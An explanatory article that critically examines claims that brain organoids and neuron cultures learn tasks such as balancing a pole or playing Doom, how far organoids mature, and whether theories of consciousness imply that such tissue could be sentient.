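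Training used a separate set of 5 to 12 neurons, and only between attempts. If the average of the last five attempts had fallen below the average of the last twenty, these neurons received a short burst of rapid pulses. If performance was holding up, the organoid was left alone. The team compared three versions:

- no training pulses at all;
- pulses to five training neurons picked at random;
- pulses to a pair of neurons picked by a reinforcement learning program, which kept a running estimate of how much each pair had helped in the past.

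Each 15-minute training cycle was followed by 45 minutes of rest. The team counted a cycle as proficient if its 90th-percentile attempt lasted at least 20.5 seconds, a threshold based on the top 1 percent of results from the best random controller they simulated. Across 16 organoids and 38 experiments, 3 of 131 cycles without training (2.3 percent) were proficient, compared with 3 of 68 (4.4 percent) with random pulses and 21 of 92 (22.8 percent) when the program chose the pulses. In further experiments where the program chose the pulses in every cycle, the rate was 45.4 percent.

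The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Cell Reports* in February 2026. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) gives the main result as 46 percent proficiency with the program's coaching against 4.5 percent with random training. These numbers closely match the preprint's, so the 46 percent almost certainly comes from the experiments with uninterrupted coaching, whereas the random cycles alternated with other conditions. The like-for-like comparison in the preprint is 22.8 against 4.4 percent, a fivefold difference rather than a tenfold one.

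Even the fivefold difference has a confound, because the random version pulsed five neurons while the coached version pulsed two. Two-neuron bursts may disturb a network less, so randomly chosen pairs would have been a better control. The statistics also share a weakness with DishBrain's, because they count each cycle separately even though an organoid's good cycles tended to cluster over several hours. Robbins and colleagues do cite the gel that improved at Pong as a reason for careful controls.

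Still, some of the change must have been in the tissue. Within an experiment, the same rules converted the pole's angle into pulses and the organoid's spikes into a push on the cart. The training pulses came only after an attempt had ended, so they could not move the cart directly. If the organoid balanced the pole for longer, its response to the input neurons had changed. In one successful organoid, responses to the angle were scattered in early attempts, but later attempts showed a consistent push around a preferred position.

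But the software did the searching. It tried pairs, tracked the results and favoured the useful ones, while the organoid got no signal that distinguished good pushes from bad ones as long as the pole was up. Even the random version contains a simple search. It disturbs the network only when the network does badly, so good states tend to last longer than bad ones, which may be why random pulses did slightly better than none. Keith Hengen, a neuroscientist at Washington University in St. Louis who was not involved, draws a stronger conclusion, that "the capacity for adaptive computation is intrinsic to cortical tissue itself." The experiment supports this if "capacity" means that something outside can push the tissue into a useful state. It gives less reason to think that the tissue would find such a state by itself.

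The effect was also temporary, and performance returned to baseline after 45 minutes of rest. David Haussler, one of the team's leaders, suspects that lasting learning will require organoids with several brain regions. He also told UC Santa Cruz that the team's aim is to study the brain and its diseases, and that replacing computers with such tissue would raise serious ethical issues, especially with human organoids.

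### Doom on a CL1

In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game in which the player moves through corridors and fights monsters. The neurons were on a CL1, the company's commercial successor to DishBrain. The CL1 has 59 electrodes, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the system at a hackathon. Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, cites the demonstration as an example of what people with little experience can build in 7 to 10 days. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* describes the play as clumsy, with frequent in-game deaths.

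Much more of this system can learn than could in DishBrain. In *doom-neuron*, the project's published code and notes, Cole explains that an artificial neural network serves as the encoder. It takes in the game's screen and the distances to nearby walls, and sets which electrodes pulse, how often and how strongly. The CL1 delivers the pulses and returns spike counts, which a decoder converts into moves. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO trains the encoder and, by default, the decoder. The cells also get feedback pulses linked to the game's rewards, and these pulses are predictable or random, as in DishBrain.

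The design therefore combines two approaches that Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) present side by side in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*. The software uses reinforcement learning, in which a system changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The feedback to the cells relies on active inference, which is based on Friston's free energy principle.

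Many parts of the system learn at once, so it is unclear which one improved. Cole says that "the CL1 is doing the learning", and there are two arguments for this. The first comes from two controls in which the software discards the real spikes and gives the decoder either zeros or random numbers. Neither version learned anything. The project's documentation on Mintlify presents such controls as the way to prove that the neurons are responsible for the behaviour.

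The tests that replaced the culture's spike counts with zeros or random numbers show only that information about the game has to pass through the culture, not that the culture learned. The decoder in the video was a weighted sum with no constant term, so if every spike count is zero, every output is zero too, whatever the weights. Random numbers carry no information about the game, so any decoder of this kind would fail both tests. The same would happen if a bundle of wires replaced the cells. The encoder could learn to send "turn left" down one wire and "shoot" down another, the decoder could learn which was which, and the system would improve even though the wires learned nothing. It would still stop working if someone replaced the wires' output with zeros. A better control would use a culture whose connections can't change, or a simulated one that always responds to a given pulse in the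 same way.

Cole's second, more relevant argument is that the reward still went up when the encoder's weights were frozen during testing. That rules out the encoder as the source of this improvement, but Cole gives no scores and does not mention freezing the decoder as well. Scientific American reports, also without figures, that the hybrid beat the algorithm running alone. Until someone publishes runs with both the encoder and the decoder frozen, nobody can say whether the neurons learned or how much.

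Some of the scepticism has gone too far. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, quotes Cole's remark that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it begins to choose the moves itself. In Cole's notes, this is a warning about an optional, more complex decoder, but the video used the simple one. Buntz also writes that the game still plays when zeros or random numbers are put in. That may well be true, but Cole claimed that the player stops improving. Buntz is right that the game, the two networks and the calculation of rewards all ran on ordinary hardware.

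Brett Kagan, the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, rejects the idea that the cells enjoy any of this. He told Scientific American that the question resembles asking whether a computer likes the reward function of a learning program. The comparison fits most of the *Doom* system fairly well, since most of it is a learning program, but it doesn't settle anything about the cells.

### How long the changes last

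Nobody has a dependable way to train this tissue yet. Robbins and colleagues write that there have been few significant advances since Bakkum's work in the 2000s. Fred Jordan, a co-founder of FinalSpark, a Swiss company that gives researchers remote access to organoids, told Spichak that training is the field's biggest challenge. Engineers can set every connection in an artificial network directly, but they can change an organoid's connections only indirectly, and the organoid keeps firing without any input. Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins University thinks a biocomputer that really learns might need several years of training.

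A $1.9 million project announced by UC Santa Cruz (2025) may lead to better measurements of learning in organoids. The project, led by Tal Sharf and funded by the US National Science Foundation, aims to test whether organoids can learn from feedback and to develop benchmarks for that learning. The team also plans to use the benchmarks to monitor organoids in case consciousness emerges.

The table sets the main experiments beside DishBrain.

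| Experiment | Tissue | Task | Feedback to the tissue | Main controls | Where the learning occurred | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DishBrain, 2022 | Flat human and mouse cultures | Pong | Regular pulses after a hit, random ones after a miss | No cells; no pulses; silence after a miss | Tissue | Within a 20-minute session |
| Brainoware, 2023 | Brain organoid | Vowel recordings | None | Decoder alone; other software | Decoder, with possible change in the tissue | Decoder weights stay; unclear for the tissue |
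| Braille reading | Brain organoids | Classifying touch signals | None | Not a test of learning | Decoder | Not applicable to the tissue |
| Cart-pole, 2024–2026 | Mouse cortical organoids | Balancing a pole | Bursts when performance fell | No pulses; random pulses | Tissue, guided by a learning program | Gone after 45 minutes' rest |
| *Doom*, 2026 | Human neurons on a CL1 | Shooting game | Pulses linked to reward | Zeros or random numbers in place of spikes | Encoder and decoder; unproven for the tissue | No figures published |

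## What recordings show about how far brain organoids mature

Brain organoids change a great deal without any training. Over months and years, new types of cell appear, neurons connect, and their firing settles into patterns that no experimenter designed. Researchers follow these changes by recording electrical activity and measuring which genes are active. Both methods show that some features of an organoid mature at about the same pace as in a developing human brain. This matters for sentience only if those features are related to feeling, and for most of them nobody knows whether they are.

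### Organoids and preterm infants

The best-known comparison with a real brain comes from Alysson Muotri's laboratory at the University of California San Diego. Trujillo, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Complex oscillatory waves emerging from cortical organoids model early human brain*, recorded cortical organoids on electrode arrays every week until they were ten months old. At two months, the whole network fired in a burst about every 20 seconds, and the interval hardly varied. Between four and six months, further peaks of firing began to follow each burst, two or three a second. By ten months the rhythm was stronger but the bursts came at irregular intervals.

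The echoes depended on signals between the cells. When the team blocked GABA, the chemical that neurons mostly use to inhibit one another, the echoes vanished but the bursts continued. When they blocked the receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory signal, the synchronized bursts stopped. Simpler balls of neurons, which lack an organoid's internal organization, never developed the echoes.

The cortex of a preterm infant also alternates between bursts and near-silence, and the bursts become more frequent as the infant gets older. Trujillo and colleagues took a public data set of 567 EEG recordings (electrical activity measured through the scalp) from 39 infants. The infants' ages ran from 24 to 38 weeks, counted from the mother's last period before the pregnancy. The data set lists 23 features of each recording. The team kept 12, most of them to do with the length and timing of bursts,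 and dropped those that make no sense for an organoid, such as synchrony between the two halves of the brain. They then trained a model to estimate an infant's age:

estimated age = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + b₁₂f₁₂

The f's are the features and the b's are weights. The training program adjusts the weights to bring the estimates as close as possible to the infants' true ages, with a penalty on large weights to keep the model from fitting noise. The team trained the model only on data from infants, then fixed the weights and entered the organoids' feature values.

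Up to about 25 weeks in culture, the age estimates were poor. After that, the average estimate rose roughly in line with the organoids' real age, though individual estimates varied a lot. Estimated and real age correlated significantly for the organoids and for infants whose data the team had held back from training, but not for mouse cultures, flat cultures of human neurons grown from stem cells, or human fetal brain cells grown in a dish.

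The headline of the university's announcement, Buschman's *Machine learning algorithm can't distinguish these lab mini brains from preemie babies*, overstates this result. The algorithm estimated an age from a list of 12 numbers, and it would do the same for any such list, whatever the numbers described. It was not used to distinguish organoids from infants. Testing that would require training an algorithm on both, and it would probably succeed, because several features differed plainly.

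The press release adds that organoids don't replicate cognitive function. The features that matched included the number of bursts per hour and the length of the longest silences, which were similar in organoids and infants both in size and in how they changed with age, but the typical length of a burst was not similar.

A correlation with age is also fairly easy to get, because a model that has learned that older infants have more bursts will assign a higher age to any network whose bursts become more frequent over the months. The control cultures show that this doesn't happen automatically, but the organoid result comes from only eight wells of tissue. The fetal cells' failure is odd if the model detects something fundamental about human brains, and it suggests that the score depends more on how a network assembled itself than on where its cells came from.

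Even if an organoid's bursts matched an infant's perfectly in timing, that would not show that they do the same thing. An infant's bursts occur in circuits connected to a body. Whitehead, Laudiano-Dray and colleagues (2026) found in *Spontaneous activation of cortical somatosensory networks depresses their excitability* that a burst in the part of the infant cortex that handles touch leaves the network temporarily less excitable. An organoid has no skin, so there is no touch for its bursts to affect. Trujillo and colleagues "do not claim functional equivalence" with a cortex of any age. Their model also cannot follow an organoid towards adulthood, because a healthy adult's EEG has no such bursts to measure. Cleber Trujillo told The Transmitter, in *Brain organoids show realistic neuronal firing rhythms*, that some colleagues were sceptical or afraid of "comparing people with a ball in a dish",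 and given these limits the sceptics had the better case.

The electrodes in that experiment were too far apart to separate individual neurons, so the recordings can't show whether the same cells fire in the same order from one burst to the next. Hernandez et al. (2026), in *Establishing mouse forebrain organoids as models of intrinsic cortical network assembly*, write that the spontaneous activity of human organoids becomes stronger and more structured as they mature. This happens without senses or training, so orderly firing in a biocomputer is not by itself a sign that the tissue has learned or perceived anything. A 2026 review, *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications*, advises treating such activity as immature and simplified.

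### Organoids that lived for years

Trujillo's recordings stopped at ten months. In August 2026 Paola Arlotta's laboratory published a study of cortical organoids that it had kept for more than five years. According to Harvard FAS's *Lab-grown brain ‘organoids’ set longevity record*, the team sampled 34 organoids at eight ages between six months and five years and measured which genes were active in single cells. Adding earlier data brought the total to nearly 425,000 cells from 110 organoids.

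Gene activity in the organoids followed the sequence of human development through gestation and into the first years of life. The team also estimated the organoids' ages from methyl groups, small chemical tags that cells attach to their DNA in a pattern that changes predictably with age. The estimates, made by a model trained on human tissue, matched the organoids' real ages, according to NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026). Zimmer describes the neurons of a five-year-old organoid as resembling those of a kindergartner.

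Other work makes this timing plausible. *Long-term maturation of human cortical organoids matches key early postnatal transitions* (2021) had already found that organoids reach postnatal stages at 250 to 300 days, about when a baby would be born. *Cell type-agnostic transcriptomic signatures enable uniform comparisons of neural maturation* applied a model trained on real brain tissue to cortical organoids from another study. The model's estimates of maturity had a correlation of 0.91 with the organoids' time in culture.

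But a five-year-old organoid does not work like the cortex of a five-year-old child. Muotri, who was not involved, pointed out that active genes are an imperfect guide to which proteins a cell makes. The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that the long-lived organoids also began to lose neuronal signals at about one year and kept losing them. Arlotta's team therefore moved other organoids, 70 days old, into a fluid with less glucose and a more natural balance of salts. After a year, all the organoids in the new fluid fired in vigorous bursts, and none in the old fluid did. The team documented this firing for only two years, so the evidence for five years of development is mostly genetic.

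Some organoids reached seven years of age, but the published measurements stop earlier. Harvard FAS writes that the laboratory still has them, while Scientific American's *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains* reports that the team has ended the experiment.

The researchers mixed immature, still-dividing cells from nine-month-old organoids with cells from 15-day-old ones. The older cells skipped the early steps of development and within two weeks made types of neuron that normally appear at around two months. The researchers concluded that the cells "retain a memory" of the steps already taken. This is memory in the sense that a dividing skin cell produces more skin cells. It is unrelated to remembering an event, the kind of memory that would worry Insoo Hyun.

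### The pain-pathway assembloid

An assembloid that copies a pain pathway can look more troubling than Arlotta's organoids, even if it is much younger. The one from Sergiu Pașca's laboratory has four parts, which represent the sensory nerves, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex. All four fired in synchrony after a dose of the chilli compound capsaicin.

A mutation known from patients visibly strengthened the synchrony in a dish, which is a real success for pain research. But we know that the mutation increases pain only because patients feel it and can describe it, and in the dish we can observe only the firing. Stronger synchrony isn't a measure of stronger feeling, since excessive synchrony is also typical of epileptic seizures. Capsaicin excites sensory neurons directly, so a chain of connected neurons would pass the signal on whether or not anything at the far end felt it.

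The experiment would have come out the same if the assembloid felt nothing, so it gives no evidence of pain. Hyun is probably right that today's assembloids are too simple to suffer, but he is confident because of what the tissue lacks, and no recording could have confirmed his view.

### Human organoids in mice without a cortex

In September 2026 Konstantin Kaganovsky, Pașca and their colleagues reported in *Nature* on human organoids transplanted into animals, which gave the organoids a blood supply and a body. In 2022 organoids transplanted into the brains of newborn rats had already grown more mature neurons than organoids in a dish and influenced the rats' behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Human cortical organoids forge functional circuits in rat brains*. But human cortical neurons take years to mature and mouse neurons only weeks, so the animal's own cells usually form the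 available connections first.

To remove the competition, the team deleted a gene that mouse embryos need to form the cortex and the hippocampus. The mice were born with about half the normal brain volume, and the researchers placed four human cortical organoids in the empty space. Cottier, in *Transplanted human ‘mini brains’ mesh with mouse minds*, reports that each organoid began with about 100,000 neurons and the graft had roughly four million within a few months. Its nerve fibres extended as far as the spinal column. In seven of the mice, human tissue made up 91.9 percent of the cortical volume after three months, according to EconoTimes' *Human Grafts Made Up 91.9% of Engineered Mice’s Cortical Tissue* (2026). The grafts also produced von Economo neurons, which nobody had documented in organoids in a dish and which may be important for social cognition in primates, elephants and dolphins.

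The transplanted organoids were ordinary ones that would have stayed small in a dish, so much of what limits an organoid's development must lie in its surroundings. In the mouse, blood brings oxygen to the whole graft, and the graft can exchange signals with a nervous system that has senses and muscles.

Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice* that the study documents the graft's anatomical integration but not its functional integration. Mouse neurons connect with the graft and its fibres reach other parts of the brain, but the graft's activity still resembles that of developing tissue. Muotri told Cottier that it is hard to separate the activity of the human neurons from that of the mouse neurons.

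Grafting the tissue into an animal also changes the ethical question. For tissue in a dish, the question is whether it can feel anything. A mouse presumably feels already, and the graft may alter what it feels. Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, argues that sentience in these animals is not a fixed property of the species and may change as the graft matures. The animal might suffer more, suffer as before but lose the usual ways of showing it, or have unfamiliar experiences that nobody knows how to interpret. In each case, researchers who rely on the ordinary signs of distress could underestimate the harm.

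The behavioural results support the worry about signs. Mice with grafts, mice without a cortex and normal mice all withdrew from heat and touch in much the same way. Lavazza notes that withdrawal doesn't settle what an animal feels. A test on which mice without a cortex look normal is unlikely to detect whatever a cortex contributes, whether human or mouse.

In a darkened chamber, the mice with grafts spent less time in the centre than either of the other groups, and they stood on their hind legs less often than normal mice. Nita Farahany and Anil Seth drew attention to these results, which researchers usually read as possible signs of anxiety. The mice also differed in coordination, and poor coordination might explain some of the results. But the mice with grafts were further from normal in the time they spent in the centre than the mice without grafts, which doesn't fit the idea that a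 graft only restores part of what the mouse had lost.

Lavazza wants repeated welfare checks as the graft develops, and more cautious rules for stopping. Part of this reasoning also applies to organoids in a dish, because a judgement about an organoid at three months may not hold at three years. Tissue in a dish is harder to check, though, because it shows no familiar signs of distress.

### Which limits remain in a dish

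Oxygen is still the hardest limit. Arlotta's organoids survived for years, but they are the size of peppercorns, and the core of a much larger one would die without working blood vessels. The mouse grafts give some idea of what could happen if a laboratory supplied organoids with such vessels in a dish.

Organoids also lack most of the brain's regions, and assembloids supply only a few at a time, without the long-range connections of a whole brain. How much this matters for experience depends on the theory of consciousness one accepts. Arlotta told Scientific American that researchers consider it "highly, highly, highly unlikely" that organoids are even faintly conscious, but should keep re-examining the question as the tissue becomes more complex.

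Other limits are easing. Survival is no longer much of an obstacle, and better culture fluids keep neurons firing strongly for longer. Organoids have lacked senses, but Arlotta's laboratory is now adding retina-like cells so that they can respond to light. She told Zimmer that she suspects the stimulation will make organoids more complex and help them last longer. Her team also hopes to use older cells' ability to skip developmental stages to produce mature tissue without waiting years, though she doesn't know whether faster development would give the same result.

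Almost all of this evidence concerns organoids, and it applies poorly to flat cultures like DishBrain's. In Trujillo's experiments, the flat cultures fired less than the organoids, varied more from one culture to the next, and did not develop on the same timetable as the infants.

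## What theories of consciousness imply for neuron cultures

A common argument against sentience in computer programs is that consciousness depends on something living nerve cells do, which a program can imitate but doesn't have. This argument doesn't apply to neuron cultures, because they are made of living nerve cells. If consciousness requires biology, a culture might one day become sentient even if no software ever could, and if it doesn't, neurons are still no less suitable a material than a computer.

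Neurons also do more than the simple units of an artificial network. Patel and colleagues describe an attempt to reproduce how one human pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex, turns input into output. This required an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers, but one layer was enough once the researchers removed the effect of a single type of receptor. Such complexity does not show that a neuron feels anything.

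Living neurons are not enough to show that a culture is conscious, because much of what neurons do in a living person involves no experience. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, point out that even philosophers who identify conscious states with brain states have to accept this. During an epileptic seizure, dreamless sleep or deep sedation, living human neurons are in their normal places in a body, yet consciousness is usually thought to be absent. Stimulating one patch of the visual system can make a person see a face, but nobody has evidence that the same patch would produce any experience if it were cut out and kept in a petri dish.

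Being made of neurons removes one reason to doubt that a culture could be conscious, but leaves open whether the neurons are organized in the right way. Theories of consciousness try to specify that organization. Mudrik et al. (2025) say the theories all aim to explain explicitly which mechanisms produce experience. They disagree about what those mechanisms are, and Croxford and Bayne cite a review that counted 22 neurobiological theories. Whether an organoid counts as conscious therefore depends on the theory one adopts, as *Human cerebral organoids and consciousness* argues. Most of the theories also concern experience in general rather than sentience in particular, and *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications* suggests that organoids, if they can have experiences at all, would have neutral ones before pleasant or unpleasant ones.

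### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, devised by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, comes closest to a yes. It equates consciousness with the information that a system holds as a whole, beyond what its parts hold separately. The measure is a quantity called Φ (phi). In an early version of the theory, one imagines cutting the system into two parts, A and B, and asks how much each affects the other:

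Φ = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

Effective information, EI(A→B), measures in bits how much part A of a system determines part B when an experimenter sets A's elements at random. Φ is EI(A→B) plus EI(B→A) for the cut between A and B that the least information crosses, after correcting for the sizes of the parts.

If two neurons, A and B, each copy what the other did a moment ago, then setting A at random determines what B does next. This contributes one bit, and the same holds in reverse, so Φ is two bits. Severing the connections reduces Φ to zero, even if both neurons keep firing as fast as before.

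In *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, Montoya and Montoya (2023) applied four groups of theories to DishBrain, which is a flat culture rather than an organoid, and found that it could be conscious only under integrated information theory. They argue that its Φ must be high because the neurons fired, responded to the game and played better with denser information. But firing rates can't establish that, as the example of the two neurons shows. A culture almost certainly has *some* Φ, because its cells affect one another. How much is unknown, and calculating it is infeasible for now because there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide n neurons into two groups. For just 100 neurons, that is over 600 billion billion billion.

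Playing a game would also make little difference in itself. On this theory, consciousness depends on the relations inside a system, so a culture in a closed loop would score about the same as one left alone in an incubator, unless playing had changed its connections. An organoid would qualify as well. According to Croxford and Bayne, Christof Koch, one of the theory's leading advocates, has suggested that certain organoids would probably have a Φ indicative of consciousness. If only a few fibres join the organoids in an assembloid, a cut between them severs very little, so the theory would place most of the consciousness in the separate organoids.

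The theory also allows for consciousness in thermostats and in expander graphs, mathematical networks in which no large part is easy to cut off from the rest, so we can't learn much from it about neurons in particular. *Illuminating consciousness*, a recent review, notes that critics have called the theory pseudoscience, but it also cites evidence that estimates of irreducible information in brain scans track how awake people are. That evidence comes from whole human brains, and it doesn't show that a neuron culture with low Φ has any experience.

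### Global workspace theory

According to global workspace theory, a human brain has many specialized systems, such as those for perception, memory, evaluation and movement, and most of their work is unconscious. On this theory, information becomes conscious when it passes a threshold, "ignites" a network that links these systems, and becomes available to all of them.

Montoya and Montoya say DishBrain has minimal attention and motor control but no long-term memory or system of values. They conclude that it doesn't meet the condition. A flat culture outside a closed loop has even fewer of these features.

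Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, are more open to the idea. They suggest that signals spreading through an organoid's networks may already be the beginnings of a broadcast. This seems premature. When a whole organoid fires at once, the signal spreads widely, as a seizure does, but there are no specialized systems to receive it and no sign that it carries any particular content.

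The parts of an assembloid could in principle specialize. But in the pain-pathway assembloid, each part passes the signal to the next, whereas a workspace needs a hub that makes the same information available to every part. Nobody has settled how small a workspace can be, which is a difficulty for the theory. If a few rudimentary systems around a shared network are enough, an engineer could probably build a workspace from neurons, and perhaps more easily from software. In a hybrid like the *Doom* system, where software calculated the rewards and chose the pulses, much of any workspace might lie outside the tissue.

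### Recurrent processing theory

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory requires less for consciousness. When light reaches the eye, activity spreads forward through the visual areas. According to the theory, this activity is unconscious, and experience arises when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. This exchange binds separate features, such as colour and shape, into one object.

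Montoya and Montoya argue that DishBrain shows little beyond the forward sweep, because its feedback connections are very limited without cortical layers or areas. This underestimates the feedback, since neurons in a flat layer connect in every direction and presumably form loops throughout the culture. But the culture does lack a hierarchy of areas that process different features. Its two pieces of information about the ball, direction and distance, arrived in the same train of pulses, so it had nothing to bind.

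Whether neuron cultures meet the theory's requirement therefore depends on what "recurrent" means. If any loop of neurons is enough, flat cultures and organoids both qualify, and so do many circuits that nobody considers conscious. Neither qualifies under a stricter reading, in which the loops have to bind perceptual features. An assembloid with senses could be the first to meet this stricter requirement. Thalamic and cortical organoids already grow connections in both directions when researchers fuse them, and retinal organoids could add a response to light. Such tissue would still need to process features separately before it could combine them.

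### Higher-order theories

According to higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. An animal that detects something red would not experience red unless another process, probably in the prefrontal cortex in humans, represented the animal as detecting it.

Nothing in a flat culture, an organoid or a current assembloid appears to form the kind of representation this theory requires. Growing an organoid patterned on prefrontal cortex wouldn't help by itself, since that region is only where human brains seem to produce the representation. The closed loop doesn't help either. In the cart-pole experiment, the coaching program, rather than the organoid, kept track of how the organoid was doing.

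These negative conclusions are firm, but they may depend on too demanding a standard. The strictest versions of the theory, which require something like a thought about one's own state, seem to exclude newborn babies and most animals. Anyone who believes that babies can feel pain has reason to distrust such a theory when it is applied to simpler systems. Montoya and Montoya add that a very basic form of consciousness in DishBrain "cannot be ruled out", but they reach that conclusion by setting aside the higher-order condition.

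### Views that tie feeling to a body

The theories most relevant to suffering connect feeling with keeping a body alive. Hunger and pain are bad for an animal partly because they signal that something is wrong with it. Bjorn Merker's version gives the central role to the midbrain, which combines information about the body's condition and needs with information about its surroundings.

No neuron culture meets that condition, because none has a body. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing current organoids to brain-dead people, who are not sentient and also lack a working brainstem. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because in brain death the cortex has usually stopped working too. Birch also sees "troubling early warning signs" and thinks that organoid research may create sentience in the near future.

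Birch and Heather Browning have suggested that, on Merker's theory, a functioning midbrain organoid would justify suspicion of consciousness. Croxford and Bayne think this misreads the theory. On their interpretation, midbrain activity matters only when it actually integrates signals from a body and an environment, and an isolated organoid receives neither. They are probably right about isolated tissue, but their interpretation makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a midbrain organoid wired to sensors is conscious.

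| Theory | Flat culture | Organoid | Assembloid | Closed-loop culture | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Yes, to an unknown degree | Yes, to an unknown degree | Yes, perhaps as several separate systems | Same as a flat culture | Also admits thermostats; nobody can calculate Φ for a culture |
| Global workspace | No | No | Not yet | No | No agreed minimum size for a workspace |
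| Recurrent processing | Only if bare loops are enough | Only if bare loops are enough | Possible later, with senses | Only if bare loops are enough | Unclear what counts as recurrence |
| Higher-order | No | No | No | No | Strict versions seem to exclude babies |
| Bodily regulation | No | No | No | No, unless a simulated body counts | Unclear what counts as a body |

Counting how many theories imply that neuron cultures are conscious would be a poor way to judge whether they are. The theories are not equally credible, and most of them were developed from research on adult humans, who can report what they see.

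### The case against organoid consciousness

Croxford and Bayne agree that no single theory can settle the matter, and look instead for conditions that many theories share. They limit their case to "disembodied" organoids, which have no sensory input and no means of acting. Their first argument, slightly rephrased, is this:

1. Only a brain that has had a body, and has sensed and acted on the world through it, has a real chance of being conscious.
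2. A disembodied organoid has never had a body.
3. So a disembodied organoid has no real chance of being conscious.

The second premise is true by definition, so the argument depends on the first. Croxford and Bayne compare consciousness to reading. A creature that had never encountered a written word might conceivably be able to read, but every reader we know of has spent a long time with text. They also point out that brains and bodies develop together, and that sensory activity prunes and strengthens the brain's connections. People born with cataracts in both eyes never gain normal vision if the cataracts are removed after age ten, while people who develop cataracts as adults see normally again as soon as surgeons remove them, even decades later.

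The cataract evidence shows that a brain deprived of early input may never do certain things well. But the patients were conscious all along, and after surgery they could see, though poorly. Their cases therefore support the view that a good visual system needs experience to develop, but they are weak evidence about what consciousness requires. The comparison with reading has a similar problem. Until recently every brain came with a body, so we would have seen the same pattern whether or not bodies were necessary. Croxford and Bayne claim only that the pattern shifts the burden of proof to those who reject their premise. They acknowledge that neither supporters of integrated information theory nor dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, have any reason to accept it.

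Their other argument is better:

1. Only systems that represent things can be conscious.
2. A pattern represents something only if some part of the system uses it that way.
3. Nothing in a disembodied organoid uses its activity that way.
4. So a disembodied organoid cannot be conscious.

Croxford and Bayne find the first premise in workspace, recurrent and higher-order theories. To support the second, they imagine seaweed that happens to wash up in the shape of the word "dragon". It isn't the word, because nothing treats it as one. Similarly, an area of an organoid that resembles the map of the body in a human cortex doesn't represent an arm, any more than a 3D-printed model with the same shape would.

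The third premise is the vulnerable one because "use" is vague. Every neuron responds to others, so if responding counted as use, any network would use its own signals. If use means guiding behaviour, a disembodied organoid clearly doesn't meet the condition, but a laptop or a self-driving car meets it rather well. Croxford and Bayne accept this, and say that people who hold such theories should worry more about those machines than about organoids.

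Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference doubted that organoids are conscious partly because they lack connections between thalamus and cortex. In a human fetus these connections reach the cortex at around 24 weeks, according to *When to create embryos or organoids for research* (Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp, 2025). The two regions then take several more weeks to synchronize well, and conscious pain is unlikely before 28 weeks. Wood and colleagues worry that organoids reach gene activity comparable to that of a 24-week fetus, and Arlotta's organoids have since gone much further. But a cortical organoid has no thalamus at any age. The worry makes more sense for assembloids that contain both regions, although even there a connection is only a precondition for consciousness, and it doesn't carry signals from a body as it does in a fetus.

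### Islands of awareness

Four years before his paper with Croxford, Tim Bayne helped make the opposite possibility respectable. In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini asked whether there could be an "island of awareness", a brain or part of one that is conscious with no sensory input and no way to act.

People can be conscious while largely cut off from their surroundings, as they are when they dream. Under the anaesthetic ketamine, patients may feel nothing of an operation and still have vivid, sometimes terrifying experiences. In severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, some patients have become so completely paralysed that they seemed brain-dead, and later recalled having been conscious. These cases show that a brain can be conscious without a working connection to the world at that moment, but it may still need to have had one in the past, since all these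 people had already experienced the world through their bodies.

Bayne and his co-authors considered three possible cases of complete isolation: brains removed from the skull and kept alive, organoids, and cortex that surgeons have disconnected to stop epileptic seizures. The surgery, called hemispherotomy, can leave half of a child's cortex in the skull with its blood supply intact but almost no neural connection to anything else. This disconnected cortex is a useful comparison for a neuron culture. If mature human cortex that developed in a body can't sustain a waking state alone, a few million cells in a dish seem less likely to do so.

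Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, tested this in ten children in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025). They recorded the awake children's brain activity before and after surgery. After surgery, the isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep, and still did up to three years later. The other half of the cortex kept its waking activity. It had also lost its connections to the isolated cortex but had kept its inputs from deeper structures, so losing those inputs probably caused the slow waves.

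Colombo and colleagues interpret the slow waves as a sign of absent or reduced awareness, but claim no more than that. Even in deep sleep, people had an experience to report in about 30 percent of cases in one survey they cite. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied the default-mode network, a set of regions that become active together during daydreaming and memory. In eight isolated hemispheres, its parts still fluctuated together much as in healthy people. The researchers consider this activity necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. It is weak evidence for an island of awareness, since the same network can persist in coma and under general anaesthesia.

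Smaller pieces of isolated cortex do even less. In animal experiments that Bayne and colleagues describe, a slab of about 10 by 6 millimetres produced only sporadic activity, at 0.03 to 0.1 events a second, while a slab several times larger settled into a sleep-like rhythm of about one wave a second. Trujillo's two-month-old organoids burst about 0.05 times a second, within the small slab's range. That may be a coincidence, and the organoids later developed more complicated activity. Still, it suggests that network-wide bursts are typical of small, isolated patches of cortical tissue.

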